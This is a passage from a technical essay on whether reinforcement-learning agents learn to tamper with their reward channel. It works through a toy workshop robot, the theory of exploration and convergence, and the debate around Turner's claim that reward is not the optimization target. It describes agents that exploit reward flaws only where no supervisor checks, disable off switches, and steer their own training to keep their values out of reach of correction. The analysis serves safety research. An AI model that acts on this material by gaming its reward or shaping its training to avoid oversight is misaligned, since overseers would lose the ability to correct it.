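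In their main experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. In both places it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest completion earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw adds 1 in either case. If the agent picks the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent receives −3.

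In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa picked the real task, tried to exploit the flaw in both simulation and reality, and got caught. Empirical Sarsa anticipated that getting caught would lead to an abort, so it exploited the simulation, where nobody was checking. Evolution strategies produced a policy that completes the task honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt call the agents that get caught arguably the best of these, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. In another test, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left alone an off switch that the other two methods learned to disable.

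For Q-learning, the proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A guard who lets one attempt in a million through satisfies this condition, provided the robot keeps exploring. Q-learning then converges to the true values, which favor tampering on step 1, so the robot reaches for the channel at the start of every episode even though the guard almost always stops it. If the guard is perfect, the entry is never updated and stays at q. With evolution strategies and a perfect guard who imposes no penalty, every policy that otherwise works earns 6.0 whether or not it keeps reaching for the channel, so reward doesn't favor either kind.

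### Two features that always agree

If the robot stores its predictions in a table, nothing it learns about other states changes its predictions about tampering. But most learning systems generalize, so training on honest work does affect their predictions about tampering.

Consider a planner that knows what its actions do but has to learn what brings reward. It predicts the reward on each step from two features:

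predicted reward = a × (work done) + b × (panel reading)

An ordinary step of work scores 0.6 on both features. The features always agree in training, so any weights with a + b = 1 predict every reward perfectly. The distal hypothesis puts all the weight on work (a = 1), and the proximal hypothesis puts it all on the panel reading (b = 1). On a tampered step, the work done is 0 and the panel reads 1.0, so the predicted reward is b. The planner therefore predicts a total reward of 9b from tampering on step 1 and 6 from working, so it tampers if b is above 2/3. Once the fit is perfect, more data of the same kind won't change b.

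Which weights training finds depends partly on units. Suppose the reading enters the model multiplied by some number s, and let c be its weight, so that a perfect fit requires a + cs = 1. Gradient descent on the squared error repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In every training example the features are in the ratio 1 to s, so the adjustments are too. If both weights start at zero, they stay in this ratio, and the only such pair that fits is

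a = 1/(1 + s²), c = s/(1 + s²).

This is also the smallest perfect fit, meaning the one with the lowest a² + c². The predicted reward for a tampered step is cs, or

s²/(1 + s²),

which exceeds 2/3 when s² is above 2.

If the reading has the same scale as the work (s = 1), tampering seems to be worth 4.5, and the robot chooses to work. If the panel shows percentages (s = 100), tampering seems to be worth just under 9.0, and the robot tampers at once. The starting weights matter too. With s = 1, training splits any error equally between the two weights, so a robot that starts with a = 0 and b = 0.4 ends with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, and tampers.

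The critical value of 2/3 is the same as the Bayes-optimal robot's threshold when tampering is irreversible, because both robots compare 6 with 9 times a number between 0 and 1. That number is the probability of the proximal hypothesis for the Bayesian robot and a weight determined by the units on a dial for the planner. The scaling therefore acts as a prior, even if nobody chose it as one. If the robots can go back to work after a failed attempt at tampering, the Bayesian's threshold falls to 2/7. The planner's stays at 2/3 because it has a single guess about the reward and attaches no value to checking it.

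### Which feature does a network pick up?

In a neural network, the counterpart of s is how readily the network learns to use each feature, which researchers mostly have to find out by experiment. The agent that ran to the right instead of toward the coin comes from the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Goal misgeneralization means that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

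Researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels of the video game CoinRun for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. Most of the coins it picked up probably lay in its path.

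The agents might have been heading for the end wall, which was always next to the coin. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent passed through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was there. So the critic and the part that chooses actions generalized differently, even though they were trained together on the same rewards, and neither generalized to the coin.

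A robot trained only on honest work might end up pursuing the work, the panel reading, or something else that occurred alongside both, such as keeping its arms moving. In the last case, it might ignore an open panel even though it isn't pursuing the work.

A little more coverage can make a large difference. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

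It is harder to predict which feature a network will prefer. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape tended to matter more than color, although their agents also learned from images of mazes and used convolutional networks. A preference found in one setup evidently can't be assumed to hold in another.

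Brown and Young trained agents to fetch either one object or, in two stages, first one object and then another, using more than 100 different training sequences. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, most of them unlike anything in its training. The choices were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object a single score correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Goals from the first stage persisted through the second, even when it no longer rewarded them.

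A small model can predict much of this. At each stage, its variables move to a nearby point that fits the new rewards. The planner that started with weights of 0 and 0.4 moved the same way, to 0.3 and 0.7. If real training works similarly, a robot that learned early to follow a dial would be more likely to pursue the panel reading later, even if its final training contained only honest work.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a situation distinguishing if pursuing a proxy goal there would do badly by the true goal. Suppose rewards are scaled so that their total lies between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average total is within ε of the best possible. They prove that if distinguishing situations make up at most a fraction ε of the training data, that policy may pursue the proxy everywhere. They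 don't model inductive bias, so the theorem shows only that this can happen.

To remedy this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the training situations in which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward. A policy that is nearly optimal against this adversary is nearly optimal under every mix of the same situations. But they assume that the reward is reliable in the situations the adversary picks, and tampering makes it unreliable. If the adversary leaves the workshop's channel open and training uses received reward, the honest robot falls short by 3.0 and the method teaches it to tamper. If training uses intended reward instead, the tampering robot falls short by 6.0 and learns to work. But designers who could supply the intended reward in tampered states would already have solved most of the problem.

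### Rare is different from never

An action that a policy tries very rarely during training can still become the policy's usual choice, but the time this takes varies enormously with the learning rule. Suppose a policy decides at the start of each episode whether to tamper immediately, for a total reward of 9, or work throughout, for a total of 6. It tampers with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only parameter. The expected reward is 6 + 3p, and since dp/dθ = p(1 − p), its gradient with respect to θ is 3p(1 − p).

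Gradient flow is gradient ascent with infinitely small steps, so θ rises at a rate equal to the gradient. The probability then grows at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × 3p(1 − p) = 3p²(1 − p)².

Dividing by the right-hand side and integrating from a starting probability p₀ to one half gives the time needed:

T = ⅓ [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)].

For p₀ = 10⁻⁶ the first term is a million and the others add about 27, so T is about 333,000. p stays below one in a thousand for all but the last 340 or so time units. An engineer who checked the policy at a random moment during this period would almost certainly see no tampering.

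The natural gradient corrects for how strongly the parameter affects behavior. It divides the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, which here is p(1 − p), so θ rises at a constant rate of 3. Since θ is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), it starts at −13.8 and takes 13.8/3, or about 4.6, time units to reach 0. Making the starting probability ten times smaller multiplies the waiting time under the ordinary gradient by ten but adds only 0.8 under the natural gradient. If the starting probability is exactly zero, neither method raises it.

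#### Coverage in policy-gradient theory

The same factors appear in the general theory. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, consider policies that have a separate parameter for each action in each state and convert these parameters into probabilities with the softmax function. The gradient for an action is then proportional to

When a softmax policy has a separate parameter for each action in each state, the policy gradient for that parameter is proportional to (how often the policy visits the state) × (how likely it is to take the action there) × (how much better the action is than the policy's average there). In a tampering state the policy never visits, the first factor is zero, so these updates don't change what the policy would do there.

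If either of the first two factors is zero, the size of the third doesn't matter. The natural gradient cancels the first two.

Agarwal and colleagues measure coverage by the distribution mismatch coefficient. They divide the share of time an optimal policy spends in each state by the probability that a training episode starts there, and the coefficient is the largest result. For one basic algorithm, their upper bound on the number of updates grows with the square of this coefficient. In the workshop, the optimal policy spends a tenth of its time in each of nine tampered states. If one training episode in a thousand starts in each of them, the coefficient is at least 100, and the bound is at least 10,000 times as large as it would be with a coefficient of 1. If no episode starts in these states, the coefficient is infinite and the bound no longer limits the number of updates.

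They also prove that softmax policy gradient converges to an optimal policy if every state has some chance of being the starting state, and they leave open whether it still does without that condition. In one example, where the states form a chain, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer, even though the policy gives every action some probability. A tiny gradient can therefore mean either that a policy is nearly optimal or that it hardly ever reaches the states where reward is available.

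*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) confirms an earlier conjecture that convergence can be exponentially slow even when it is certain. In the paper's hard cases, the best action in a later state becomes less likely until the policy has improved in earlier states.

Something similar would happen in the workshop if tampering took two actions. Suppose the robot opens the panel on step 1 and can then turn a dial on step 2, for eight steps of full reward, or go back to work for 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. If it turns the dial with probability x, opening the panel is worth 8x + 5.4(1 − x). This exceeds the 6 it would get from working all ten steps only if x is above 0.23. A robot that starts out turning the dial 1% of the time will therefore learn to open the panel less often. Whether it ever tampers may depend on it learning about the dial before it stops opening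 the panel.

Even with three actions and a single state, the initial policy can greatly affect how long training takes. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two initial policies that both choose the worst action 94% of the time. The one that starts with 5% on the best action and 1% on the second best is close to optimal after 100 updates. With these two probabilities swapped, the policy first shifts toward the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

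#### When the gradient comes from samples

All these results use exact gradients, as if the robot were told how much reward it would get by tampering. A real robot has to estimate this from its own episodes. If it tampers with probability 10⁻⁶ in each episode, a run of 100,000 episodes has only about a 10% chance of including any tampering. Without an example, the natural gradient has no tampering to reinforce.

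*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that a sampled method still reaches the optimum in one-step problems like this choice between 9 and 6. After t updates, the expected shortfall is at most C/t. But C grows with the inverse square of the best action's lowest probability during training, so if that action starts with probability 10⁻⁶, C includes a factor of at least 10¹².

Language models trained by reinforcement learning show the same pattern. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded several models for producing one particular movie quote. A model that initially produced it 3.52% of the time reached 99.9%, one that started at 0.48% reached 10%, and one that started at 0.00% stayed there. The 0.00% estimate comes from 10,000 samples, so the true probability could still be one in ten thousand.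 In practice, a behavior that is said never to occur is often just too rare for the amount of training used.

Partial credit can change this. When Clay and colleagues gave more reward for text closer to the quote, the model that had started at 0.48% reached nearly 50%. A reward channel could provide partial credit by accident. If a small nudge to the panel raised the reading slightly and a larger nudge raised it more, the robot could learn to tamper fully without first doing so by chance.

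A common training objective divides the reward by a constant c and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If tampering earns 9 and not tampering earns 6, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting odds of tampering by e^(3/c). With c = 1, a one-in-a-million chance of tampering rises to only about 20 in a million, however long training lasts. It would reach one half only if c were about 0.22 or lower. The starting model therefore limits the final policy under this objective, as well as how quickly training reaches it.

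Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare a behavior can be before reinforcement learning fails to pick it up, in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on a text game in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. They edited the training games to control how often a model would switch tools after the key failed twice. Reinforcement learning then compared attempts at the same puzzle in groups, so a model could learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switched and won.

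When switching made up at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it rarer. With four to eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it. Across 400 runs, a run had even odds of learning to switch when its expected number of successful groups was about 35. That number is specific to this game and training setup, but if it carried over to the workshop, a robot that tampers once in a million episodes would need about 35 million episodes to have even odds of learning to tamper.

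In most runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool on all nine tested puzzle rules or on none. In one run, it never tried that tool on one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because switching had been rewarded on the others. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues interpret this as the model learning a general skill. Similarly, a robot that has never touched the workshop's panel might tamper with it after successfully exploiting other devices. Experimenters have tested for this directly by giving language models tampering tasks held out of training.

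### Learning from a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a record of past behavior without letting it try anything new. The record will usually lack some actions, and a method that guesses their value may choose them because it guessed too high. The standard remedy, called pessimism, subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value, with a larger penalty the less often the action appears in the record.

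Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyze such a method without assuming that the record covers everything. They show that its shortfall depends on how well the record covers the actions of an optimal policy, not on gaps elsewhere. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can do much better in the worst case. If the record leaves out what an optimal policy does, some of the shortfall is unavoidable.

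In the workshop, a record of honest work contains no data about tampering, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot keeps working. It misses 3.0 in received reward per episode, but no method could reliably have found that reward from this record, and the robot's designers would be happy with the outcome.

This can hold even when the rewards in the record are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) took records of a simulated hopping robot and replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. Policies trained on the altered records still often hopped better than the policy that had produced the original record. They show that pessimism gives an agent an incentive to stay, over the long run, in situations the record covers. If every policy that does so behaves well, the agent will too, almost regardless of the reward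 labels. A record of competent, honest work would protect against tampering, because staying close to it means continuing to work.

The protection fails if the record contains many examples of successful tampering. Suppose a simplified penalty subtracts 9/√n from the value of a plan that appears n times in the record, and honest work appears so often that its penalty is negligible. Tampering is then worth 9 − 9/√n, which exceeds the 6 from honest work once n reaches 10. Li and colleagues note that broader data improves the best policy an agent can learn from correct rewards, but can also make the agent more sensitive to incorrect ones.

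The robot also loses this protection if it goes back to collecting its own data with a standard exploration method. As Jin and colleagues point out, their penalty is the usual exploration bonus with its sign flipped. The offline robot stayed away from the panel because the panel had a count of zero, and that same count would now give the panel the largest bonus in the workshop.

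## Can an agent avoid learning to tamper by choosing what it explores?

A guard can keep tampering out of the training data by blocking the reward channel. An agent that foresees how tampering would change it might do the same without a guard, by avoiding the channel. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) popularized this idea as part of a wider argument that trained agents mostly won't pursue reward.

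Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A reward optimizer in the workshop tampers on step 1.

### Turner's argument

Turner begins by describing how reward changes a learner. In his example, someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the first bite triggers a reward in the brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as the thought that the restaurant is nearby or that it would be fun to see friends. It strengthens a thought about reward only if the person had one. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, they would become slightly more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner grants that this is a path to wireheading, but he doesn't think it is the usual one.

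He then imagines an AI that learns to put trash in a can while a person presses a reward button after each success. The network has been processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the rewards strengthen its computations about those things. Suppose the AI later works out what the button does. Pressing it would make the AI more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that.

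The convergence theorems apply only to a learner that tries everything. Capable agents will explore more selectively, so they may never try the button. Turner argues that if the theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually travel across the world to try cocaine.

An agent that cares about its task also has a reason not to press the button. If the trash-collecting AI understands that pressing it would make it care about the button instead, it can predict that less trash will get put away. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. He advises designers to keep the button away from an AI until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do.

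Suppose the workshop robot has come to care about finished parts, and that one episode of tampering would make it tamper in half of the next 100 episodes. Touching the panel on step 1 would then lose 6.0 in intended reward immediately and another 50 × 6.0 = 300 later. This robot gives no weight to the extra 3.0 in received reward. A robot that touches the panel by chance early in training, before it cares about finished parts, doesn't weigh these losses. It receives 9.0, and training reinforces the actions that led to that reward.

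So the argument explains how an agent could keep caring about its task, but it gives less reason to expect that concern to develop first. Turner does expect an AI to learn other motives before it learns to care about reward, but he says he holds this view weakly. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, points out that an AI would probably also want to control the button for a reason unrelated to reward, which is to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values.

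### Which agents does this cover?

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and the simpler, earlier REINFORCE. A model-free agent learns directly which actions to take, while a model-based agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. The essay itself had a wider scope, since Turner had considered a few model-based agents and thought the main lessons would carry over.

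Turner makes an exception for AIXI, which he says "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors show that "always" is too strong, but Turner's reason for setting AIXI aside doesn't depend on this. AIXI calculates each action's expected reward and chooses the action with the highest, so its behavior doesn't depend on which habits training has strengthened. Turner knows of no real training method that has AIXI as its limit.

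Language models are a more important exception. In 2022, Turner considered why an AI wouldn't think early in training that putting trash away leads to reward, and have that thought strengthened. He replied that if the room were blue, one could equally ask why it wouldn't think that putting trash away leads to blue walls. This is a fair reply for a network that starts from random weights. But developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, some of it about reinforcement learning, so it already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. In 2025, Turner wrote that he hadn't understood this in 2022, and that training on human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts". He now considers the question empirical.

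For the planner that predicted reward from the work done and the panel reading, a head start for the panel reading was enough to cause tampering. Pretraining could give a model a similar head start toward reward, but it could also give it one toward the task, since the same text describes what finished parts are for. We can't tell from Turner's argument which head start would be larger.

### Small gaps on every step

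Turner also addresses the argument that training must produce reward optimizers because it selects for high reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects exactly as strongly as for getting reward, so an agent that pursues reward has no advantage over one that pursues the goal or red objects.

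This is true only if the three always coincide. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that they rarely do. He expects training to favor systems that choose actions for the reward they predict, because a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward that way than by trying to complete the task. Incomplete exploration would produce an agent that tries to complete the task only if the reward function matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition".

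Lukas Finnveden considered Turner's account plausible if reward differs from what the designers want only when the AI seizes control of the reward, but less plausible if the two always differ slightly. For example, a model trained on human feedback can almost always get slightly more reward by working out what the person will rate most highly.

The workshop as defined is the case that favors Turner, because received and intended reward agree exactly until the robot tampers. To get the other case, suppose the robot can also do showy work, in which it spends part of each step polishing whichever side of the part faces the camera. A step of showy work has a received reward of 0.65 and an intended reward of 0.5. At the start of each episode, the robot decides whether to work this way throughout, and it initially does so one time in ten. Under the same gradient flow that took 333,000 time units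 to bring the probability of tampering from one in a million to one half, showy work needs only

(1/0.5) × [1/0.1 − 1/0.9 + 2 ln 9] ≈ 27.

| Behavior | Received total | Intended total | Starting probability | Time to reach one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showy work | 6.5 | 5.0 | 1 in 10 | 27 |
| Tampering on step 1 | 9.0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 333,000 |

Showy work gains the robot 0.5 over honest work, a sixth of what tampering gains, but the robot learns it more than 12,000 times sooner than it learns to tamper. Staying away from the panel doesn't change this.

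A robot that has learned showy work isn't necessarily pursuing reward, though. Polishing the visible side earns the whole extra 0.5 and gives the robot no reason to touch the panel. Christiano's argument is stronger if the gaps vary. If the workshop has twenty foremen with different tastes, the robot needs either twenty habits or the single rule of doing whatever the present foreman will reward, and only the rule helps when a new foreman arrives.

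Even that rule may not lead the robot to tamper with the panel. A robot that wants the foreman's approval would leave the panel alone if it expected the foreman to disapprove, but it might still tamper by persuading the foreman to give it top marks for no work. Small gaps can therefore make a robot stop caring about the work, but they don't determine which link of the reward channel it will care about instead.

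Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a model-based reinforcement learner, replied to Finnveden that slightly higher reward doesn't always win, because regularization can favor another policy. For example, the objective that divides reward by a constant c and penalizes moving away from the starting model multiplies the odds of showy work by e^(0.5/c). With c = 1, the probability rises only from 10% to 15%, however long training lasts, but with c = 0.1 it rises to 94%.

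### Staying away on purpose

Byrnes had also replied directly to Christiano, proposing to soften Turner's thesis to say only that an agent won't necessarily try to maximize reward. Suppose reward and task completion occur together in the first examples an agent encounters. The agent might come to want to complete the task, to get the reward, or both, and Byrnes finds it hard to predict which. If it mostly wants to complete the task, and by then understands its situation, it may deliberately avoid situations where one occurs without the other, just as he avoids highly addictive drugs. The reward function then has to match the task only in the situations the agent allows itself to enter.

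This works for the panel, which is in one place, so the robot can walk around it, but not for showy work, which the robot has a chance to do on every step. The robot could try never to polish the visible side, but whenever it does so by chance, training strengthens the habit. Byrnes's reply therefore shows that Christiano's claim isn't true in general, though the claim still largely holds for systems trained on human ratings.

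The agent must also avoid tampering almost completely. A robot that tampers with a constant probability of one in a million per episode will do so about 1,000 times in a billion episodes. If it instead becomes more careful with practice, so that its probability of tampering in episode n is 10⁻⁶/n², the expected number of attempts never exceeds about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, however long training lasts. If the probability is 10⁻⁶/n, the expected number grows without limit, so the robot would in theory make the infinitely many attempts that the convergence theorem requires. But the expected number would reach one only after roughly e^1,000,000 episodes.

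An agent can avoid learning to tamper this way only if it controls its exploration. Many training algorithms make the agent take random actions, whatever it would otherwise choose. If a random action opens the panel once every thousand episodes, the robot can prevent this only by changing the algorithm or staying out of reach of the panel. Turner expects a capable agent to have such options, because its learning process is part of the world it acts on.

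Another difficulty, which Daniel Filan raised, is that a complicated training environment should reward trying new things in case they turn out to be good, and an agent with this habit will tend to find whatever brings the most reward. Turner replied that experience would refine the habit, so that the agent tries new things unless they would obviously change its values for the worse. He compared this to his own curiosity, which extends to math and art but not to a life of crime. He wasn't very confident that AI would work the same way.

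The comparison with drugs is less reassuring than it seems. Some people do become addicted, and Matthew "Vaniver" Gray noted that others avoid heroin because they have heard what happened to people who used it. The first robot to find a panel has no such reports. Turner suggested that designers could tell the AI how pressing the button would change it. He thought this information would be useful to an AI with almost any values.

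Byrnes would be glad if agents could permanently avoid wireheading, but he didn't present avoidance as a safety measure. He doesn't want agents to lock in their values before those values are exactly what the programmers intend. A robot that came to value showy work before it understood its training could avoid correction in the same way. If it knew that one foreman punished polishing, it would have reason to avoid that foreman's shifts.

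### Raspberries and blueberries

Turner gave Christiano an example of an agent that avoids a higher reward. In training, the agent has received a reward of 1 for each raspberry, and it now faces a maze containing a blueberry that would give a reward of 100. The agent foresees that getting the blueberry would make it pursue blueberries in the future and get fewer raspberries. It therefore never enters the maze, so training never reinforces getting the blueberry.

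Another reader was puzzled because *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper on how trained systems can acquire goals of their own, seems to predict the opposite. In its example, an agent that likes raspberries gets the blueberry on purpose so that training won't change that preference. Byrnes answered that training in the paper acts on the policy as a whole at the end of each episode, rather like evolution, while he had in mind an agent that learns continuously during its life.

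Suppose the workshop trains a large population of robots and, after every episode, copies each one in proportion to its received reward. A tampering robot receives 9.0 and an honest one 6.0, so the ratio of tamperers to honest robots grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation. If one robot in a million tampers at first, tamperers are the majority after 35 generations. A robot that cares about the work and wants copies of itself to survive should tamper throughout training and go back to work afterward, because its line will die out if it stays honest.

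If reward instead strengthens whatever part of the robot produced the rewarded action, tampering strengthens the tendency to tamper. A robot that cares about its work should then leave the panel alone, because that concern would survive only if the robot was rewarded for working. Under the other kind of training, the same concern leads it to tamper.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights that contributed to an action, which seems to match the kind of training Byrnes describes. But as the reader's question suggests, an agent might get the blueberry because it thinks "I should get blueberries", or because it thinks that getting them now will protect its pursuit of raspberries. If training strengthens the second thought, the agent keeps its original goal and gets better at earning reward to protect that goal. Avoiding the blueberry makes sense only if the agent expects training to strengthen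 the action but not the reason behind it, and the agent may have no way to check this.

The reader also suggested a test, while calling the idea hare-brained. Designers could use both kinds of training and tell the agent which kind applies in each episode. If the agent consistently earned more reward when the designers were selecting whole policies, they could conclude that it was reasoning about its training. They could also leave the episodes unlabeled, so that an agent trying to protect its values wouldn't know which strategy to use.

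### Evolution and imagined experience

Turner supports his case with an analogy to evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an organism's genes in later generations. People don't generally make maximizing that fitness their goal, which shows that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it. But the analogy is much weaker evidence about how often selection for reward will produce a reward optimizer, because that may depend on how the selection works.

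Christiano thought that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. Cohen, whose magic box argument concerns an ideal reasoner, replies similarly in his interview with Hear This Idea. He says evolution is a slow and fairly dumb process that is still acting on us. If people survive for many more generations, he expects more of them to pursue genetic fitness explicitly. He accepts that a training process with large gaps between updates might also fail to produce a reward maximizer, but he expects better algorithms to discard less rewarding policies much faster.

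Cohen also notes that evolution and training algorithms can differ in more than speed, because evolution learns only from lives that organisms have actually lived. Sperm banks haven't existed for long, so evolution hasn't had time to adapt human behavior to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks, find which policies would do well there and improve them in advance.

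Model-based training is a serious problem for an agent that tries to avoid learning to tamper. The workshop robot may never go near the panel, but if its training algorithm has a model that predicts a reading of 1.0 after tampering, the algorithm can generate imaginary episodes in which the robot tampers and train the policy on them. To prevent this, the robot would have to control which episodes the algorithm generates as well as its own actions. However, the algorithm needs an accurate model, and data from honest work alone doesn't show whether reward depends on the work or the panel reading. General knowledge of how panels and dials work might resolve this ambiguity.

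The interviewers also asked Cohen whether it is a mistake to think of models as receiving reward. One compared training to breeding from the best dog in each litter, where no dog ever gets a treat or learns to want one. Cohen thinks part of the disagreement is verbal. Others would say that an agent simply wants to win at chess, while he would say that it is convinced that reward comes from winning. He prefers his wording because it draws attention to the enormous inductive bias such an agent needs to rule out every other explanation of its rewards.

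Cohen's other reply is that an agent is unlikely to maximize reward far better than any person without trying to. This is persuasive for an agent that earns high reward across many unfamiliar tasks, where no fixed set of habits would be enough. It is weaker for the workshop, where a robot can earn 6.0 in every episode by repeating one motion. Cohen also thinks that an agent will be less capable if it becomes certain of one explanation when its experience fits several. But the workshop robot would be less capable only in situations where the explanations predict different rewards, and its designers may be content for it never to enter those situations.

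### Agents that plan

Jacob Cannell objected that the blueberry example combines two incompatible kinds of agent. He argued that an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, so any sensible model-based agent would get the blueberry unless other considerations intervened. He bet that EfficientZero, an existing model-based algorithm, would do so. Another commenter replied that such an agent can foresee the reward and still choose according to a learned value function, its estimate of how promising each situation is, which needn't agree with the predicted reward. Cannell answered that planning would correct the function.

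In the workshop, the robot's choice depends heavily on how far ahead it plans. Suppose its model correctly predicts a reading of 1.0 after tampering. At each step, the robot simulates some number of steps ahead, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses its value function to estimate the reward for the rest of the episode. From experience, the value function assigns 0.6 to each remaining step of honest work. It was never trained on a state where the robot stands idle beside a doctored channel, so it might assign 0 per step there because no work is getting done, or 0.6 because every step so far has been worth 0.6.

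| Steps simulated | Value function assigns 0 to idling | Value function assigns 0.6 to idling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never tampers | Never tampers |
| 3 | Tampers on step 8 | Tampers on step 1 |
| 5 | Tampers on step 5 | Tampers on step 1 |
| 8 | Tampers on step 1 | Tampers on step 1 |

If the robot simulates five steps ahead and its value function assigns a low value to idling, tampering on step 1 seems to be worth 4.0 and working 6.0, so it works. By step 5, working to the end is worth only 3.6, so it tampers. If it simulates the whole episode, the value function has no effect and the robot is an ordinary reward maximizer. It can tamper without ever having touched the panel before, so limiting its exploration would not have prevented this.

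Gwern and Turner have argued about the same point in the case of AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Gwern sees the network as a cache that reduces the amount of search needed. With enough search, he argues, errors in the network's estimates no longer affect the program's choices, which depend only on the true reward for winning. Turner replies that in practice the choices depend mostly on the network's learned judgments. He accepts that reward would be the target of a system that mainly searched for reward directly, and has suggested that the key factor is probably how much of the computation is search. The table supports both views, since Gwern is describing the bottom row and Turner the rows above it.

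Memory can have a similar effect in a model-free agent, as in Gwern's example of the network that learned to switch levers. Suppose the workshop robot has memory, was trained without a model in many workshops, each with a different machine that brings reward, and can see its reward at every step. If it bumps into the panel on step 3 and the reward reading jumps to 1.0, it may leave the channel as it is and collect 8.2 by the end of the episode. This robot can start tampering without a weight update, whereas Turner's agent protects its values by preventing one.

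## Does limited capacity make a learned policy less likely to tamper?

Limited capacity makes tampering less likely if every situation calls for a different trick, but it can make tampering more likely if one trick works everywhere. The original workshop is too small to show either effect, but a building full of workshops can.

Capacity can be limited in three ways. A policy can store only so much, because its network has a fixed number of parameters. It can do only so much computation before each action, however much it has stored. And training may never find a policy that would fit within both of those limits. A larger network usually relaxes all three limits, so their effects are hard to separate in experiments that vary only size.

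### Twenty rooms

Suppose the robot now works in a building with 20 rooms, each with its own job and its own reward panel, and spends one ten-step episode in each. As before, honest work brings a reward of 6 per room, and tampering on the first step brings 9. If the robot has no rule for a room, it stands idle there and gets no reward. A rule for doing the job in one room takes up 1 unit of capacity. A rule for tampering in one room takes up 3, because the robot has to know where the panel is, how to open it and which dial to turn.

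Work yields 6 reward per unit of capacity and tampering yields 3, so a robot with little capacity does best by learning to work in as many rooms as it can. Once it can work in every room, it can use spare capacity to replace work rules with tampering rules. Each replacement uses 2 more units of capacity and adds 3 reward.

The best policy with 20 units of storage therefore works in every room and gets a total received reward of 120. With 22 units, it tampers in one room. With 40, it tampers in half the rooms and receives 150, and with 60 it tampers in all of them and receives 180. The intended reward falls from 120 at 20 units to 60 at 40 units and 0 at 60 units. If tampering takes many special rules, a limit on storage protects the designers, but this protection weakens gradually as the robot's storage grows.

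We can also add one general tampering rule, such as "find whatever sets the reading and turn it up", which takes up 15 units and applies in every room. With 14 units, the best policy still works in 14 rooms and receives 84. With 15, it tampers in every room, which raises the received reward to 180 and cuts the intended reward from 84 to 0. A designer who watched the robot's capacity grow from 1 unit to 14 would have seen only steady improvement.

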